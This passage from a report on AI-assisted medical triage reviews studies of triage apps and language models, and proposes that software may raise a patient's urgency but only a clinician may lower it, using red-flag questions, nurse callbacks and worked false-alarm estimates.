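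The application recognised 93.9% of the patients whom the doctors considered urgent, but it correctly rated only 28.7% of the others as non-urgent. It rated 51.1% of all patients as more urgent than the doctors did, and 6.3% as less urgent.

None of these studies establishes whether software makes more triage mistakes than people do. Most use a nurse's or doctor's decision as the correct answer, so the human's error rate is zero by definition. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* lists a 2024 Italian study that did compare health professionals with ChatGPT on 30 written cases. The study found ChatGPT too unreliable to replace them, but the model it tested is now old.

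Clinicians disagree with each other about urgency. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician about 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the test's accepted range in only six. For a fair comparison, a clinic could have a second nurse reassess a sample of cases without seeing the first decision, then check what happened to the patients.

### Rules that can only raise urgency

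The evidence best supports letting software raise a patient's urgency but allowing only a clinician to lower it. This is the medical counterpart of the approve-only rule. Raising urgency runs at level 3, and telling a patient that she can wait stays at level 2. Nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement on real patients, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts.

In the first part, ordinary code gives every patient a short list of red-flag questions for their complaint. If the patient answers "yes" to any of them, the code raises the case to a fixed urgency level. If an answer is missing or unclear, the case goes to a person. Nothing else in the conversation can cancel the result, including a normal blood test, a relative's reassurance or the model's reasoning. Under this rule, the young man who had thought about taking pills would have seen the crisis line in every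 version.

The code has to use patients' answers to direct questions instead of searching their messages for keywords. Keyword rules caught only 6% of hazards in the Medicaid messages, whereas the Turkish questions caught 94% of urgent cases. The patients and definitions differed, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it arises because keyword rules depend on how patients describe their symptoms. A keyword rule fails if a patient writes "my chest feels funny", but she can still answer a direct question about chest pain.

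The language model can still match a rambling description to the right list of questions, and it can raise the urgency if it detects something the list doesn't cover. If it chooses the wrong list, the patient won't be asked the question that matters, so she should confirm the complaint, and the code should run both lists when two could apply. Patients whose complaints fit no list should go straight to a nurse. In the Turkish study, 970 of the 3,244 people who registered had a complaint outside the 11 categories.

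Letting either the rules or the agent flag an emergency reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose the rules alone would catch 60% of emergencies with 95% specificity, and that their errors are independent of the agent's. Together they would miss an average of 0.8 of the 20 emergencies, compared with 2 for the agent alone, and would raise 142 false alarms instead of 98. Adding the rules wouldn't reduce misses if they overlooked the same emergencies as the agent. When Basu and colleagues combined Claude with Gemini, the pair caught no more hazards than Claude did alone.

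The second part bans reassurance that no clinician has reviewed. Even the cautious Turkish application's low ratings were unreliable. It classed 372 patients as non-urgent, but the doctors considered about 75 of them, or one in five, to be urgent. A low rating should therefore only give the patient an ordinary place in the queue. The agent can write, "A nurse will read this by 3 pm. Call an ambulance if you become short of breath." It should not write that the symptoms don't sound serious, or offer an appointment next week in a way that implies this.

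The third part is a fast route to a person. For the clearest signs, such as a drooping face or severe trouble breathing, the software should immediately show a fixed message to call an ambulance, because waiting for a nurse would waste time. Other alarms should connect the patient to a nurse within minutes, and the nurse should phone any patient who stops replying after an alarm. Software that advises patients in this way may need clearance as a medical device (see "What the law keeps for a person").

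### Whether over-triage would flood the service

False alarms can harm the patients the system is meant to protect. If every alarm sent someone to an emergency department, the false alarms in the example would cause 142 needless visits per 1,000 contacts, and people with real emergencies would wait longer. An urgent label is also less useful when most patients have it. The Turkish application rated 84% of patients as urgent, while doctors rated 54% as urgent, so its ratings could hardly have helped staff decide whom to see first.

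Sending most alarms to a nurse makes the workload more manageable. In the combined example, the software raises about 161 alarms per 1,000 contacts, which would take about 13 hours of nursing time at five minutes per call. If all 1,000 contacts came in one day, the clinic would need at least two nurses on the phones, and probably a third at busy times to keep waits short.

The objection is right if the rules are badly chosen. If the Turkish application's error rates applied to the same 1,000 contacts, it would raise about 718 alarms and the calls would take 60 hours, so the clinic might as well have nurses speak to everyone.

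Better questions can prevent some over-triage. In the Turkish application, patients with pain who reported no serious sign rated their pain on a slider that started at 5 out of 10. The application classed anyone who left it there as urgent. Over-triage exceeded 70% for both headache and low back pain. The application would probably avoid many false alarms if it made patients choose a number before continuing and did not let pain alone set the category.

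ChatGPT Health's accuracy on non-urgent cases rose from 34% to 95% when the written cases included findings such as temperature or test results, but its results on emergencies did not improve. A nurse should therefore see these findings when deciding whether to lower a patient's urgency, but the software shouldn't use them to cancel a red flag.

The clinic should record how many alarms each question raises and how many emergencies it alone catches. A clinician should decide which questions to drop, because a question about a rare condition may catch nobody for a year and still be worth asking. The clinic should also recheck a random sample of cases where a nurse lowered the urgency. If nurses wrongly dismissed one real alarm in 20, the clinic would miss about one more emergency per 1,000 contacts, which is more than the software misses in the combined example.
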